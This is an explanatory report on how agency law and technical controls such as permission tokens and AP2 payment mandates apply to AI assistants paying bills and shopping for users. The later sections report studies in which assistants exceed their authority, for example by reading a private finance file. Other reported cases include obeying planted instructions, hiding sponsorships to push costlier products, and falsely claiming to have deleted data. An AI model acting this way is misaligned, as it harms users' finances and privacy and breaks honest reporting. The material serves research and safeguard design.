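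GAO investigators also tested the screening of guardians by applying for certification in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina as two fictitious people, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number. They were certified or met the requirements for certification in all four states, and nobody checked the credit history or the Social Security number.

When the GAO returned to the subject in 2016, it still could not say how common abuse by guardians was. Court officials in the six states it contacted had no reliable figures on abuse, and some did not have complete information on how many older people had guardians.

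## Legal arguments on whether an AI assistant can be an agent

Courts could have rejected the guardians in the GAO's cases, ordered them to repay the money or sent them to prison. They can do none of this to software, so lawyers disagree about how much of the law on human representatives can apply to an AI assistant. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an apparent consensus that an assistant is not legally an agent, though some scholars dissent. That leaves open who is responsible for the assistant's acts and whether anyone owes its user a duty of loyalty.

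### The assistant as a tool

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt writes that law professor Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, has compared such programs to a typewriter or a fax machine. On this view, if an assistant orders a phone, the order is the user's own.

Every U.S. state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that covers electronic contracts, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an *electronic agent*, but the drafters' comments explain that they meant a tool. They reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

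Section 14 of the Act, which Texas enacted as the *Automated Transaction* section of its Business and Commerce Code, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If a user's assistant accepts an offer from a phone company's sales software while she is asleep, she may have a contract. Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comments, what her software does is her act. One example in the comments is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory data. She therefore can't disown an order merely because her software placed it, but she may still have other defenses, such as mistake, because the order's effect depends on the circumstances.

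This can leave the user worse off than if she had relied on her brother. Suppose she authorizes her helper to pay only the two monthly bills, up to $300, and the helper signs her up for a $1,000 handset. If her brother did this, he acted without actual authority, and the phone company can hold her to the deal only if she gave it reason to believe he had authority. Otherwise the company has to pursue him for acting without it. But if the helper is an AI assistant, the company can argue that she placed the order herself.

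The best argument for the tool view is that treating the assistant as an agent might leave the phone company with nobody to hold liable. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, points out that principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law therefore stops being useful when software is most independent of its user. A user could also escape responsibility by supervising her assistant as little as possible.

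The Act's rules on errors give a shopper limited help. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that she and a shop could agree on a safeguard, such as an alert when her assistant tries to exceed a spending limit. If the shop ignored the safeguard and the assistant overspent, she might be able to reverse the purchase. But most shoppers have no such agreement. Another rule covers a person who makes a mistake while using someone else's software, for example by typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she reports the mistake promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. The drafters wrote this rule for a human using the shop's machine, so it does not cover a mistaken order for 100 by her own assistant. She would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake.

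The Act also excludes checks and bank transfers governed by other commercial law. It can help determine whether she owes the phone company for a handset, but other rules, including federal Regulation E, determine who bears the loss from many unauthorized payments.

The drafters expected the tool view to become harder to sustain. In their comments, they foresaw software that could learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Matthew Scherer, one of the dissenters Kolt cites, argues that agency law already allows for agents who use discretion and sometimes defy instructions. Calling an assistant a tool may also settle what the user owes the shop without settling what the assistant's provider owes the user.

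### Agency law as a guide to design

Kolt leaves open whether an assistant could ever be a legal agent, and suggests that the case may grow stronger as assistants become more independent. Either way, Kolt thinks agency law can guide the people who design and regulate them. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law professor, take the same view in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). Both papers start from the premise that nobody can write instructions that cover everything.

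In agency law, *implied authority* lets an agent do what he reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows the agent to spend up to $100. One carrier charges $95 and the post office charges $75. An agent who doubts that the post office will deliver on time may reasonably choose the $95 service. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

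Riedl and Desai also mention a real shopping assistant that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Asking for eggs does not set a price limit, but a sensible human helper would probably have called the user first. Kolt suggests training assistants to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. But each question takes some of the time the user hoped to save, so a designer still has to decide which surprises justify an interruption.

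Under agency law's default rule, an agent may generally appoint a *subagent* to do part of the job only if he reasonably believes the principal consents or if an emergency prevents him from asking. When an assistant passes a task to another program, a designer could similarly require the user's approval before that program gets into her account. Riedl and Desai add that the shop or bank should be able to learn whom the assistant is acting for. An assistant that logs in with a shared password hides that information.

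Kolt is less hopeful about the methods that usually make agents obey. Commissions and fines motivate people because they want money, which an assistant has no use for. Matthew Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, observes that programming an assistant to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The problem is also often competence, and incentives won't stop an assistant from misreading a bill. People cannot easily monitor software that works faster than they do, and a second program that monitors the first, as in arrangements like Meta's Sentinel, may have the same faults.

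Shawn Bayern, another scholar Kolt cites, thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by software. His objection to applying the whole doctrine in court is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to borrowing a rule about when to ask or delegate. But a provider can ignore borrowed rules without breaking any law.

### The danger of a misleading analogy

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that comparing AI assistants to legal agents can do harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, warned that the comparison invites consumers to assume an assistant is bound by loyalty and responsibility as a legal agent is. A user who believes this may check the assistant less often, even though its provider may have promised her very little. The earlier version notes that providers' terms of service often cap their liability,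 require private arbitration and bar group lawsuits.

Their main legal objection is that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while several companies shape an assistant's behavior. One trains the model, another may run it, and a third adds tools and hidden instructions. The user controls only her own request. It may also be unclear whom the assistant represents. In one of their examples, a traveler asks an airline's own assistant for a flight under $300. The assistant seems to be working for her, but it belongs to the airline, and she is at best a third party to the agency relationship.

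Cheong and colleagues then argue that assistants cannot reliably perform the duties an agent owes. An agent must tell his principal what she would want to know, but they describe an assistant that said it had deleted certain names when the names were still in its working memory for that session. A contractor can estimate the price of a renovation, but they cite tests in which the computing one model used for the same coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs. Under the duty of care, courts judge a lawyer against what a competent lawyer would do, and they use licensing exams, professional codes and past malpractice cases to help decide what that is. There is no comparable professional standard for assistants, although they do have test scores.

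These are good reasons not to advertise an assistant as a loyal representative, but weaker reasons to conclude that nobody should owe the user a duty. A law firm's client also depends on partners, clerks and outside suppliers she never meets, yet she can still hold the firm responsible. An assistant's unreliability might even strengthen the case for holding some company responsible for it.

### The provider as fiduciary

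The obvious candidate for the user's legal agent is the assistant's provider. Consumer Reports, a consumer organization that was exploring whether to develop its own assistants, describes an "intermediary" model in which the provider would deal with shops under its own identity, using permissions the user has granted, instead of logging in as her. The provider would then be her legal agent and might owe her a duty of care. Consumer Reports also proposes a duty of loyalty that would require the provider to run the assistant in her best interests.

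Existing law could allow an AI assistant's provider to serve as the user's legal agent. A power of attorney can name a company as agent, and the Social Security Administration already appoints organizations as representative payees. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that if anyone is the legal agent, the provider is the only plausible choice.

The law professor Jack Balkin made a similar proposal in 2015, arguing that companies holding large amounts of personal data should owe duties like those of a financial adviser. Critics, including the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, doubted that a platform could be loyal to many users whose interests conflict. Cheong and colleagues think assistants fit agency law better than earlier platforms did, because users give assistants particular tasks. For example, a provider could faithfully pay one customer's phone bill without acting against another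 customer's interests.

A provider's loyalty to its user also cannot extend to helping the user commit fraud. This limit is not specific to software, because human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions either.

Contract terms are a more serious obstacle. The parties can agree to narrow many of an agent's duties, and the provider writes the agreement, which the user accepts with a click. A statute could set minimum duties to every user that the terms cannot remove, much as the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* does with good faith. Without such a minimum, a provider could call itself the user's agent and disclaim most of the consequences in the same agreement.

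Lawyers also disagree about the test for liability. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, and some scholars would treat the provider as the employer. Cheong and colleagues reply that courts decide such cases by considering factors such as drunkenness or personal motives, which do not apply to software. They nevertheless agree that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Kolt would similarly consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The provider of a bill-paying assistant would usually be liable under both tests.

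Agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. Kolt points out that a large company might therefore avoid building a specialized financial assistant and leave the work to smaller companies with less money for testing or compensation. Holding general assistants to the same standard when they pay bills would reduce that incentive. A harder gap to close is that a user who installs and runs the software herself may have no provider to hold responsible.

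### A right to act through an assistant

The duties discussed so far would protect the user from her own assistant. Two papers from 2026 instead address websites that block assistants. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorized assistant. It compares the assistant to a browser, which a website generally does not get to choose for its visitors.

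They add the conditions that websites disclose how they treat assistants and that assistants identify themselves. A website could still restrict assistants, but only in response to a concrete risk such as fraud, overloaded servers or a threat to other people's privacy, and only if no milder measure would work. Protecting itself from competition would not justify a restriction.

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to argue for *certified delegation*, a more cautious proposal. A platform could not refuse an assistant merely for being automated if it met standards for authorization, security and record-keeping, but could refuse one that did not. In their model, if a platform can block assistants freely, users and providers will invest too little in making them work well, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. If users instead have an unconditional right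 to delegate, providers may spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform or on other people. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so they explain this trade-off but do not measure it for any real bank or shop.

Pattison and colleagues also have to explain why a service that may stop a subscriber from lending her password to a friend should have to accept her AI assistant. They answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, whereas the assistant gains nothing and would never have been a customer. This is true of the software, but they overlook its provider, which may earn money from every task. A website's operator could fairly ask why it should bear the cost of another company's business. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge the cost and report that, according to platforms, an assistant answering one request may generate 20 times as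 much traffic as a person.

Banks have a stronger objection, because they may have to replace money that goes missing. A bank required to accept AI assistants would presumably want the protection that the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* gives banks for accepting agents in good faith. That protection could shift losses from an assistant's mistakes back to the user. The bank would have less reason to insist on it if the assistant's provider had accepted liability and could pay.

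American law does not yet give users a general right of this kind. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which Pattison and colleagues describe as very close to their own work.

### What the law expects of a representative

Whichever view prevails, the rules for agents and payees were designed for people who have agreed to serve, understand the job, and have something to lose. A provider could meet some of these conditions on the assistant's behalf.

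| What the law expects | In a human agent or payee | In an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to serve | He accepts the appointment or applies to SSA | The provider can agree in its terms |
| Understanding of a duty | He can recognize that a particular payment would betray her | Nobody can supply this for each payment |
| Fear of a lawsuit or prosecution | He may lose money, his reputation or his freedom | The provider can fear lawsuits and fines; the software cannot |
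| Assets to pay with | His savings and wages, which may be small | The provider can pay, or buy insurance |
| A record that can disqualify | A conviction or earlier misuse of benefits | The provider or a version of its software can have a record |

Understanding is the hardest of these to replace. The provider's staff may know what loyalty requires, but none of them is thinking about a particular user's phone bill when the assistant pays it. A current model can also explain the duty, but it may not act on it. Cheong and colleagues describe an assistant that correctly identified the risks of leaving certain programs running when asked about them in general, yet did nothing about the ones it had started. The law could avoid this problem by judging only what the assistant did, and holding the provider liable if a careful agent would not have made the payment.

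The threat of punishment also affects a company differently than a person. A nephew tempted to take $2,000 from his aunt has to consider prison before he acts. A provider decides how much to spend on preventing errors months before they happen, and may find it cheaper to compensate the few customers who complain. Fines and group lawsuits can make prevention the cheaper option, so terms that bar group lawsuits can weaken a provider's incentive to prevent errors.

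A regulator would be reluctant to bar a large AI provider with a disqualifying record, because millions of users might lose their bill-paying assistant on the same day. When SSA removes a payee who stole, by contrast, it has to find a new payee only for the people he served. Barring one version of the software, or one kind of task, would be a more credible threat, but the provider would have to keep versions distinct and tell the regulator when it changed them.

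### When merchants pay the provider

Although an assistant has no wish to enrich itself, its provider does. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her assistant finds it for $425 and for $450 but buys it at the higher price because the provider has a deal with that seller. They compare this with a human agent whose principal gives him $10,000 to buy 100 widgets. He buys them for $9,000, bills her for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference.

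Both principals have paid too much, but the human agent is easier to catch. Anyone who compares the seller's $9,000 invoice with the agent's $10,000 bill can see the $1,000 difference. The user's records show no discrepancy, because the seller charged $450, she paid $450, and the purchase was within her limit. She would discover the problem only by learning about the $425 offer, and she used the assistant so that she would not have to search for offers herself.

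The money is also spread differently, in small amounts across many users. If the seller paid the provider a $5 commission, making the provider hand it over would return only a fifth of the user's $25 loss, and she is unlikely to sue over either amount. Across a million similar purchases, however, users would lose $25 million and the provider would earn $5 million, perhaps without any employee having looked at any of the orders.

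Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026). Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, concealed the sponsorship, and promoted services such as payday loans when given hidden instructions to do so. The test is evidence that a provider could steer its users with a few lines of text, but it doesn't show how many providers do.

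A provider can earn a commission without costing the user money. If the seller that pays the $5 also charges the lowest price, $425, the user gets the best price and the provider still profits. The provider would still breach the traditional duty of loyalty unless the user knew about the commission and agreed to it. Under the looser loyalty rule in the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, which its drafters wrote with relatives in mind, the user would have to prove that a better offer existed and that she missed it because of the commission.

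Kolt discusses reversing that burden by presuming disloyalty until the provider justifies the choice. The provider has the search results and the merchant contracts, so it can produce the evidence much more easily. Disclosure would be a milder remedy, but a user who sees a "sponsored" label on the $450 item still would not know that a $425 one exists. Lawmakers could also forbid the payments. Cheong and colleagues point to California's law on talent agencies, which bars agents from sharing fees with the employers who hire their clients. Without merchant payments, providers would have to charge users, and some people who now get an assistant free might not want to pay for one.

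For the user with two bills, a narrow grant of authority removes most of this conflict. If the assistant may pay only Valley Electric and Northline Telephone, and only the amount billed, it never chooses between sellers, so its provider cannot sell influence over that choice. The assistant still reads her bills, though, and the provider could profit from the information in them unless it also owed her a duty of confidentiality.

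## Technical tests of whether AI assistants stay within their permissions

For the user with two bills, a narrow grant of authority is useful only if something keeps the assistant within it. A human agent reads the power of attorney and chooses whether to obey it. With an AI assistant, the user can also set limits that a payment company's computers check, so that a forbidden payment fails. This works for limits on payees or amounts, but much less well for an instruction to pay only genuine bills. For that instruction, she has to rely on the assistant's judgment, which researchers tested on a large scale in 2026.

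### Permission tokens and signed delegation

A *permission token* is a small digital file that sets out what its holder may do on a website and until when. People already use tokens when they let a calendar app read their flight bookings without giving it the airline password. The issuer signs each token with a secret key that only it holds. Anyone can check this digital signature to see who issued the token and whether it has been altered since.

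South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extended this system to AI assistants. In their design, a user who wants her phone bill paid would go through these steps:

1. She logs in with a company that vouches for her identity and issues a token describing her.
2. She registers her assistant with the same company, and the assistant gets a token of its own.
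3. She signs a *delegation token*. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the assistant may do, when the permission expires, and where a website can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The assistant presents the tokens to the phone company, whose computer checks the signatures, the scope and the date before letting it in.

The phone company then knows that it is dealing with software, whom the software is acting for, and what that person has allowed, none of which it could learn from a shared password.

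South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as the folders or accounts an assistant can open. Ordinary software enforces resource limits reliably because it can list the permitted folders and refuse access to the rest. A task is much harder to reduce to a list of operations. South and colleagues think that letting the assistant interpret a plain-English description of the task is too unreliable to be the only safeguard, since a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They propose having an AI model translate the description into exact rules, which the user would then check for mistakes. They left the question of how accurately models can do this for later research.

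An assistant may also pass part of a job to another program, such as one that reads scanned bills. This sub-assistant should get less authority than the main one, perhaps permission to read one bill for ten minutes but not to pay it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls this narrowing *attenuation*. It points out that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, and that each further sub-assistant needs another token nested inside the last.

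Ibrahim and Li propose keeping a record of who has delegated what to whom, and checking every action against the whole chain of delegation and the current conditions. An employee could then let an assistant read her mailbox only while the assistant is running inside the company's network. They support this design with mathematical proofs and speed tests on artificial data, but not with trials of real assistants.

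### The $300 instruction as a payment mandate

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as a shared method for assistants to make payments. It uses two kinds of signed record, called *mandates*. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the assistant may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies how much it may spend and on what terms.

If the user is present, she approves the finished purchase herself. Otherwise, she signs *open* mandates in advance that contain only her limits, and the assistant later fills in a *closed* mandate for one purchase and signs it with its own key. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant checks the closed checkout mandate against the open one, while the user's wallet company and, where relevant, the card network do the same for the payment mandate. Ordinary program code, not an AI model, must make these checks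 and run the screen where the user approves a mandate.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that an open mandate can contain. A single mandate for the whole of 2027 would not reproduce the $300 clause. The budget is a running total that never resets, so with a budget of $3,600 for the year the assistant could spend all of it in January. A monthly recurrence limit allows only one payment a month, so the second bill would fail. The user could get much closer by signing 12 mandates, one for each month. January's might look like this:

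| Instruction | Entry in the January mandate | Can the payment system enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only Valley Electric and Northline Telephone | The two companies as allowed payees | Yes |
| Pay only from the account ending in 4417 | That account's debit card as the only allowed payment method | Yes |
| Pay at most $300 for both together | A budget of $300 and at most two payments | Yes, if somebody keeps a running total |
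| Pay only in January 2027 | Payment dates from January 1 to 31 | Yes |
| Pay the full amount billed | None, but the payment must belong to a checkout that the company has signed | Partly |
| Pay only for service at her home | None | No |
| Pay only genuine bills | None | No |
| Send her a list of payments each month | None | No |

A payment to a company not on the list would fail regardless of what the assistant concluded about the bill. But if Valley Electric charged her for a neighbor's meter, the payee, amount and date would all look correct, and only the assistant could notice the problem.

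A checkout mandate can also list the items that the assistant may buy, which might keep a new handset off the phone bill. However, the current version cannot spread one list over separate purchases. The user would need a separate mandate for each bill to limit what each company may sell her, and she would lose the shared $300 cap. She could allow $200 for electricity and $100 for the phone, but a $220 electricity payment would fail even in a month when the phone cost $50.

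Confusion over units can also cause drafting errors. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $300 is written as 30000. It gives no unit for the budget and shows 1000.00 as an example. If a developer wrote 30000 for the budget, meaning $300, and the payment company read it as dollars, the cap would be $30,000.

### Who does the checking

These limits protect the user only if a company enforces them. A company can check a payee against the mandate alone, but to check a budget it also needs a record of every earlier payment. According to its documentation in mid-2026, FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates, recorded budget and recurrence limits but did not yet enforce them. With a checker like that, and no other company tracking the payments, the assistant could pay $300 several times in January.

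The user's bank may not know what the user has authorized an assistant to do. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for card payments made by AI assistants. Meanwhile, a bank can still cap spending on a card or block a merchant without knowing the user's instructions.

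AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows one company to fill several of the protocol's roles, so an assistant's provider may run both the approval screen and the wallet. Those checks would still constrain the AI model, but they would not be independent of the provider, just as Meta's Sentinel is not independent of Meta.

The assistant also drafts the mandate that the user signs. Suppose a fraudulent email gives it the wrong web address for Valley Electric. It could put that address in the mandate, and the user might approve it because the name looks right. The payment to the impostor would then pass every later check. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reached the same general conclusion, that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a payment reflects what the user wanted. They identified 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rated eight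 of them high-risk in at least one arrangement of the companies and software involved. They built their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment to examine.

### How often assistants exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether assistants stay within their permissions when it is technically possible to exceed them. They developed 286 tasks, in areas such as shopping, finance and office work, from 44 documented cases in which an assistant had gone beyond its user's instructions. For each task, they specified in advance which acts would exceed the user's permission and made sure the assistant could finish the job without them.

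The researchers ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The assistants exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework.

In one run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure, which was in the assistant's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing. But most of the overreach occurred in runs where the assistant completed its task. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 1,209 also included an action the assistant had no permission to take. A user who checked only whether the task was done, such as whether a bill was paid, would miss all of these unauthorized actions.

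Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the assistant to exceed its authority in one of them. That probably overstates the rate in everyday use, because they built the tasks from known failures and included pressures to overstep. On the other hand, they counted only the acts they had listed in advance, so they missed some other overreach, and their tasks were short. Their results are better evidence of what affects the rate than of how often a bill-paying assistant would overstep.

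Models exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, so more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The surrounding software mattered more for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A provider could therefore affect how well an assistant keeps to its limits by changing the software around the model, without changing the model itself.

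Assistants exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted a simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking caused the lower rate, because an assistant may ask more readily in cases it already understands. The simulated user was also always available and always refused forbidden proposals, whereas a real person may be unavailable or may approve a forbidden proposal, especially after answering many questions.

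### Vague instructions

An assistant can also overstep because the instruction was unclear. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model had to choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one example, a user asks an assistant to clean up the generated files in her downloads folder. Her words cover both moving a thumbnail image to the trash, which is reasonable, and deleting it permanently, which is riskier.

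Three computer science students judged the same 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79, so a sensible human helper might also have hesitated over many of the scenarios. By the students' majority view, the models acted when they should not have in 20% to 59% of the relevant cases.

Pochampally then turned 48 scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked the user less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its task attempts. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Even so, a provider would be unwise to test a model's caution only by asking it what it would do.

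The models did far better with exact rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that determined whether to act or ask, and their accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 100%. When the policies were in ordinary language, their only errors were unnecessary questions. They also made the right choice at all 17 decision points taken from a retail customer service test.

This is encouraging for the $300 clause, which mostly consists of exact rules. It is weaker evidence of how an assistant will behave when a user just tells it to look after the bills. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off limits. It argues that when a test states the permitted scope in the instruction, it measures whether a model can match text rather than whether it can infer the limits itself.

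### Planted instructions

A *planted instruction* is text that an outsider puts in a web page, message or document to make an assistant do something its user did not ask for. A human agent who found such a note inside an electric bill would probably ignore it, but an AI model receives both the bill and its user's request as text and may mistake the note for part of the request.

Zhang and colleagues compared planted instructions with ordinary pressures in 87 pairs of matched tasks. For a bill-paying assistant, an ordinary pressure might be a warning that an unpaid bill will soon incur a late fee.

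| Model | Exceeded its authority after a planted instruction | Exceeded its authority under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The lower rate for planted instructions may reflect developers' efforts to resist them. It does not make them the smaller danger, because an attacker chooses what the assistant should do and can keep trying, whereas a late fee warning is not an attempt to steal. But a provider that defends only against attackers will miss many of the cases in which assistants exceed their permissions.

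AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions, so it treats every assistant as a potential attacker and uses hard limits to contain the damage. Under the January mandate, a planted instruction could not make the assistant send money to a new payee. It might still make the assistant pay a stranger's Valley Electric bill, but the loss could not exceed $300 that month.

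Payment limits don't protect information. Aviv and colleagues cite an earlier study in which malicious content made a shopping assistant leak its user's data despite signed mandates. An assistant can also read more than it should even when no one is attacking it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's bank activity to help budget a trip. To prevent this, the user has to restrict what the assistant can read as well as what it can spend.

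### Hard limits compared with legal duties

Under power of attorney law, an agent cannot perform certain dangerous acts, such as making gifts or changing beneficiaries, unless the document expressly allows them. Software can copy this rule closely. For example, a bank could exclude beneficiary changes from the access tokens it ordinarily issues to AI assistants and require a separate signature for a token that includes them. This would protect the user better than the law does, because the bank would block a forbidden act instead of leaving the user to sue over it.

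Mandates also help with limits that outsiders would not otherwise know about, such as the car seller's $8,000 minimum. A mandate includes the limits that a merchant or payment company has to check, so a company that receives one can hardly claim it didn't know them.

Purpose limits, such as the rule that a payee must spend benefits on the beneficiary, are much harder to turn into code. The standard payment limits can restrict where a coat is bought and how much it costs, but not who will wear it. They do not cover loyalty either, so a provider can steer a user to a more expensive offer to earn a commission without violating any technical limit, as long as the price is within her cap. AP2's checks limit the harm a bad choice can do, but they do not make the agent look for a good one, as loyalty would require.

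Hard limits would also block payment of the $389 electricity bill in a cold month, as the written power of attorney does. The assistant could then ask the user to approve that one payment.

### Technical revocation

To revoke a token, the user tells the company that issued it, and that company marks it as canceled. Some websites check with the issuer at every request, so they reject the assistant's next request. Others check only the token's signature and expiry date. This is faster and works even when the issuer's computers are down, but the website will accept a canceled token until it expires.

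If an assistant receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and the user revokes it at 10:05, a website that does not check with the issuer could accept it for another 55 minutes. The law has a similar gap when a principal dismisses her agent but the bank has not yet heard. Software can shorten the gap by making tokens expire within minutes, so that the assistant must keep renewing them and the issuer can refuse the next renewal.

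Copies are harder to deal with. A user who also shared her password has to change it, and even then she may not be protected, because some websites leave existing sessions logged in. A copied mandate is less dangerous, because AP2 ties each open mandate to the assistant's secret key, which a thief would also need. This protection does not help if the user has stopped trusting the assistant, which already has the key.

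A sub-assistant's access can also outlast the permission it came from. Suppose the main assistant gave its bill-reading sub-assistant a separate 24-hour token at 9:00. Revoking the main assistant's token at 10:05 may leave the sub-assistant's token valid until 9:00 the next morning, unless the website checks that every permission it depends on is still valid. The shared record that Ibrahim and Li propose would deal with this, but only for services that check the record, because removing the user's grant to the main assistant would also invalidate the sub-assistant's permission.

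AP2 largely leaves the assistant's own software to manage live mandates, so a user who distrusts her assistant may have to ask that same software to stop. AP2 therefore recommends giving each mandate the shortest expiry that lets the assistant finish its task. If the user with two bills signed all 12 monthly mandates in advance, the assistant would start the year with authority to spend up to $3,600. If she signed one each month, it would never have authority to spend more than $300, but she would have a monthly chore. In an emergency she could ask her bank to block the debit card, which would stop the assistant's payments and all her others on that card.

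## Studies of whether people decide for themselves when they have a helper

Signing a new mandate every month protects the user only if she reads it first. Supported decision-making depends on a similar assumption, that people who have the final say will use it. In their 2013 review, *Supported Decision-Making*, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell looked for evidence of this. They found almost no evidence about how people and their supporters reached decisions, how good those decisions were, or how the arrangement affected the person with a disability. They thought supported decision-making could empower people but could also leave them more open to manipulation.

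Several small pilot projects have since reported results, most of them favorable. Hamilton (2023) reviewed some of them for the National Center for State Courts in *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* and still found systematic research lacking. Research on AI assistants is newer but already includes large randomized experiments.

### What the pilots found

The most detailed evaluation comes from Massachusetts, where nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities each chose two to ten supporters. *Supported Decision Making Pilot* (Pell and Mulkern, 2016) draws on 31 interviews with the nine, their most involved supporters and the staff. Staff and participants identified 72 decisions made with support between March 2015 and July 2016, 15 of them financial. One participant was unhappy with a bank's fees, learned from a supporter that other banks charged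 differently, and switched to a free account. Another went to a class reunion and accepted a ride with friends who had been drinking, although the supporters had warned against it.

The ride was risky, but it is better evidence of independence than the bank account, because when a person follows a supporter's advice, an outsider can't easily tell which of them made the decision.

All nine participants called the experience positive. A court ended one man's guardianship, and the people participants dealt with acted on their decisions without asking for proof of capacity. Pell and Mulkern found no abuse or financial exploitation. However, with only nine participants, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 28%, even if the interviews would have exposed every case. The participants were also volunteers who already had people committed to them. The law firm that helped run the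 pilot paid for the evaluation, and the care managers who arranged the interviews worked for the firm's partner.

One supporter said that a woman in the pilot now read the menu and told the waitress what she wanted, whereas her family used to order for her. The pilot had no comparison group, so nobody can say whether the agreement caused the change. The regular attention might have had the same effect, or she might have started ordering for herself anyway. A fairer test would have offered supporters to half of the volunteers at once and to the rest a year later, and compared the two groups during that year.

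Pell and Mulkern cite one national comparison, which found that adults receiving disability services were more likely to have ordinary jobs and to choose how to spend their own money if they had no guardian. This may be because courts appoint guardians mainly for people who find such things harder. But that difficulty can't fully explain who gets a guardian, because the share of these adults under guardianship ranged from 8% in Louisiana to 84% in Missouri.

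New York's pilot was much larger. According to Hamilton, it recruited 79 people with cognitive disabilities and 200 volunteers over five years, but only a handful of the original recruits completed an agreement. This is partly because facilitation was slow. The people who finished were therefore probably the most determined, or had the most willing families, so little can be inferred from their good experiences about the others. Relatives reported fewer of the worries that might have led them to seek guardianship, except those who were already guardians.

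In an early Australian project, 26 people chose friends and relatives as supporters. Hamilton reports that the participants gained wider support networks and more control over their lives, and that the method became a workable alternative for those who had been under guardianship. A Virginia project included ten young adults, and by the end the five who had guardians wanted to change or end the guardianship. Hamilton mentions no comparison group in either project, so it is unclear how much of the change came from having a supporter and how much from joining a project that encouraged people to speak up.

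Larger reviews have mostly focused on questions other than whether people choose differently with a supporter than they would without one. In *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*, Casey, Trayer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 81 papers on how adults with intellectual disabilities and their helpers saw everyday decisions, which techniques the helpers used, and what got in the way. In mental healthcare, Francis, Johnson and Wilson (2024) screened 5,137 articles for *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare*. They describe wide agreement among professionals that patients should help plan their own care, but much slower progress in practice.

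### How supporters influence a choice

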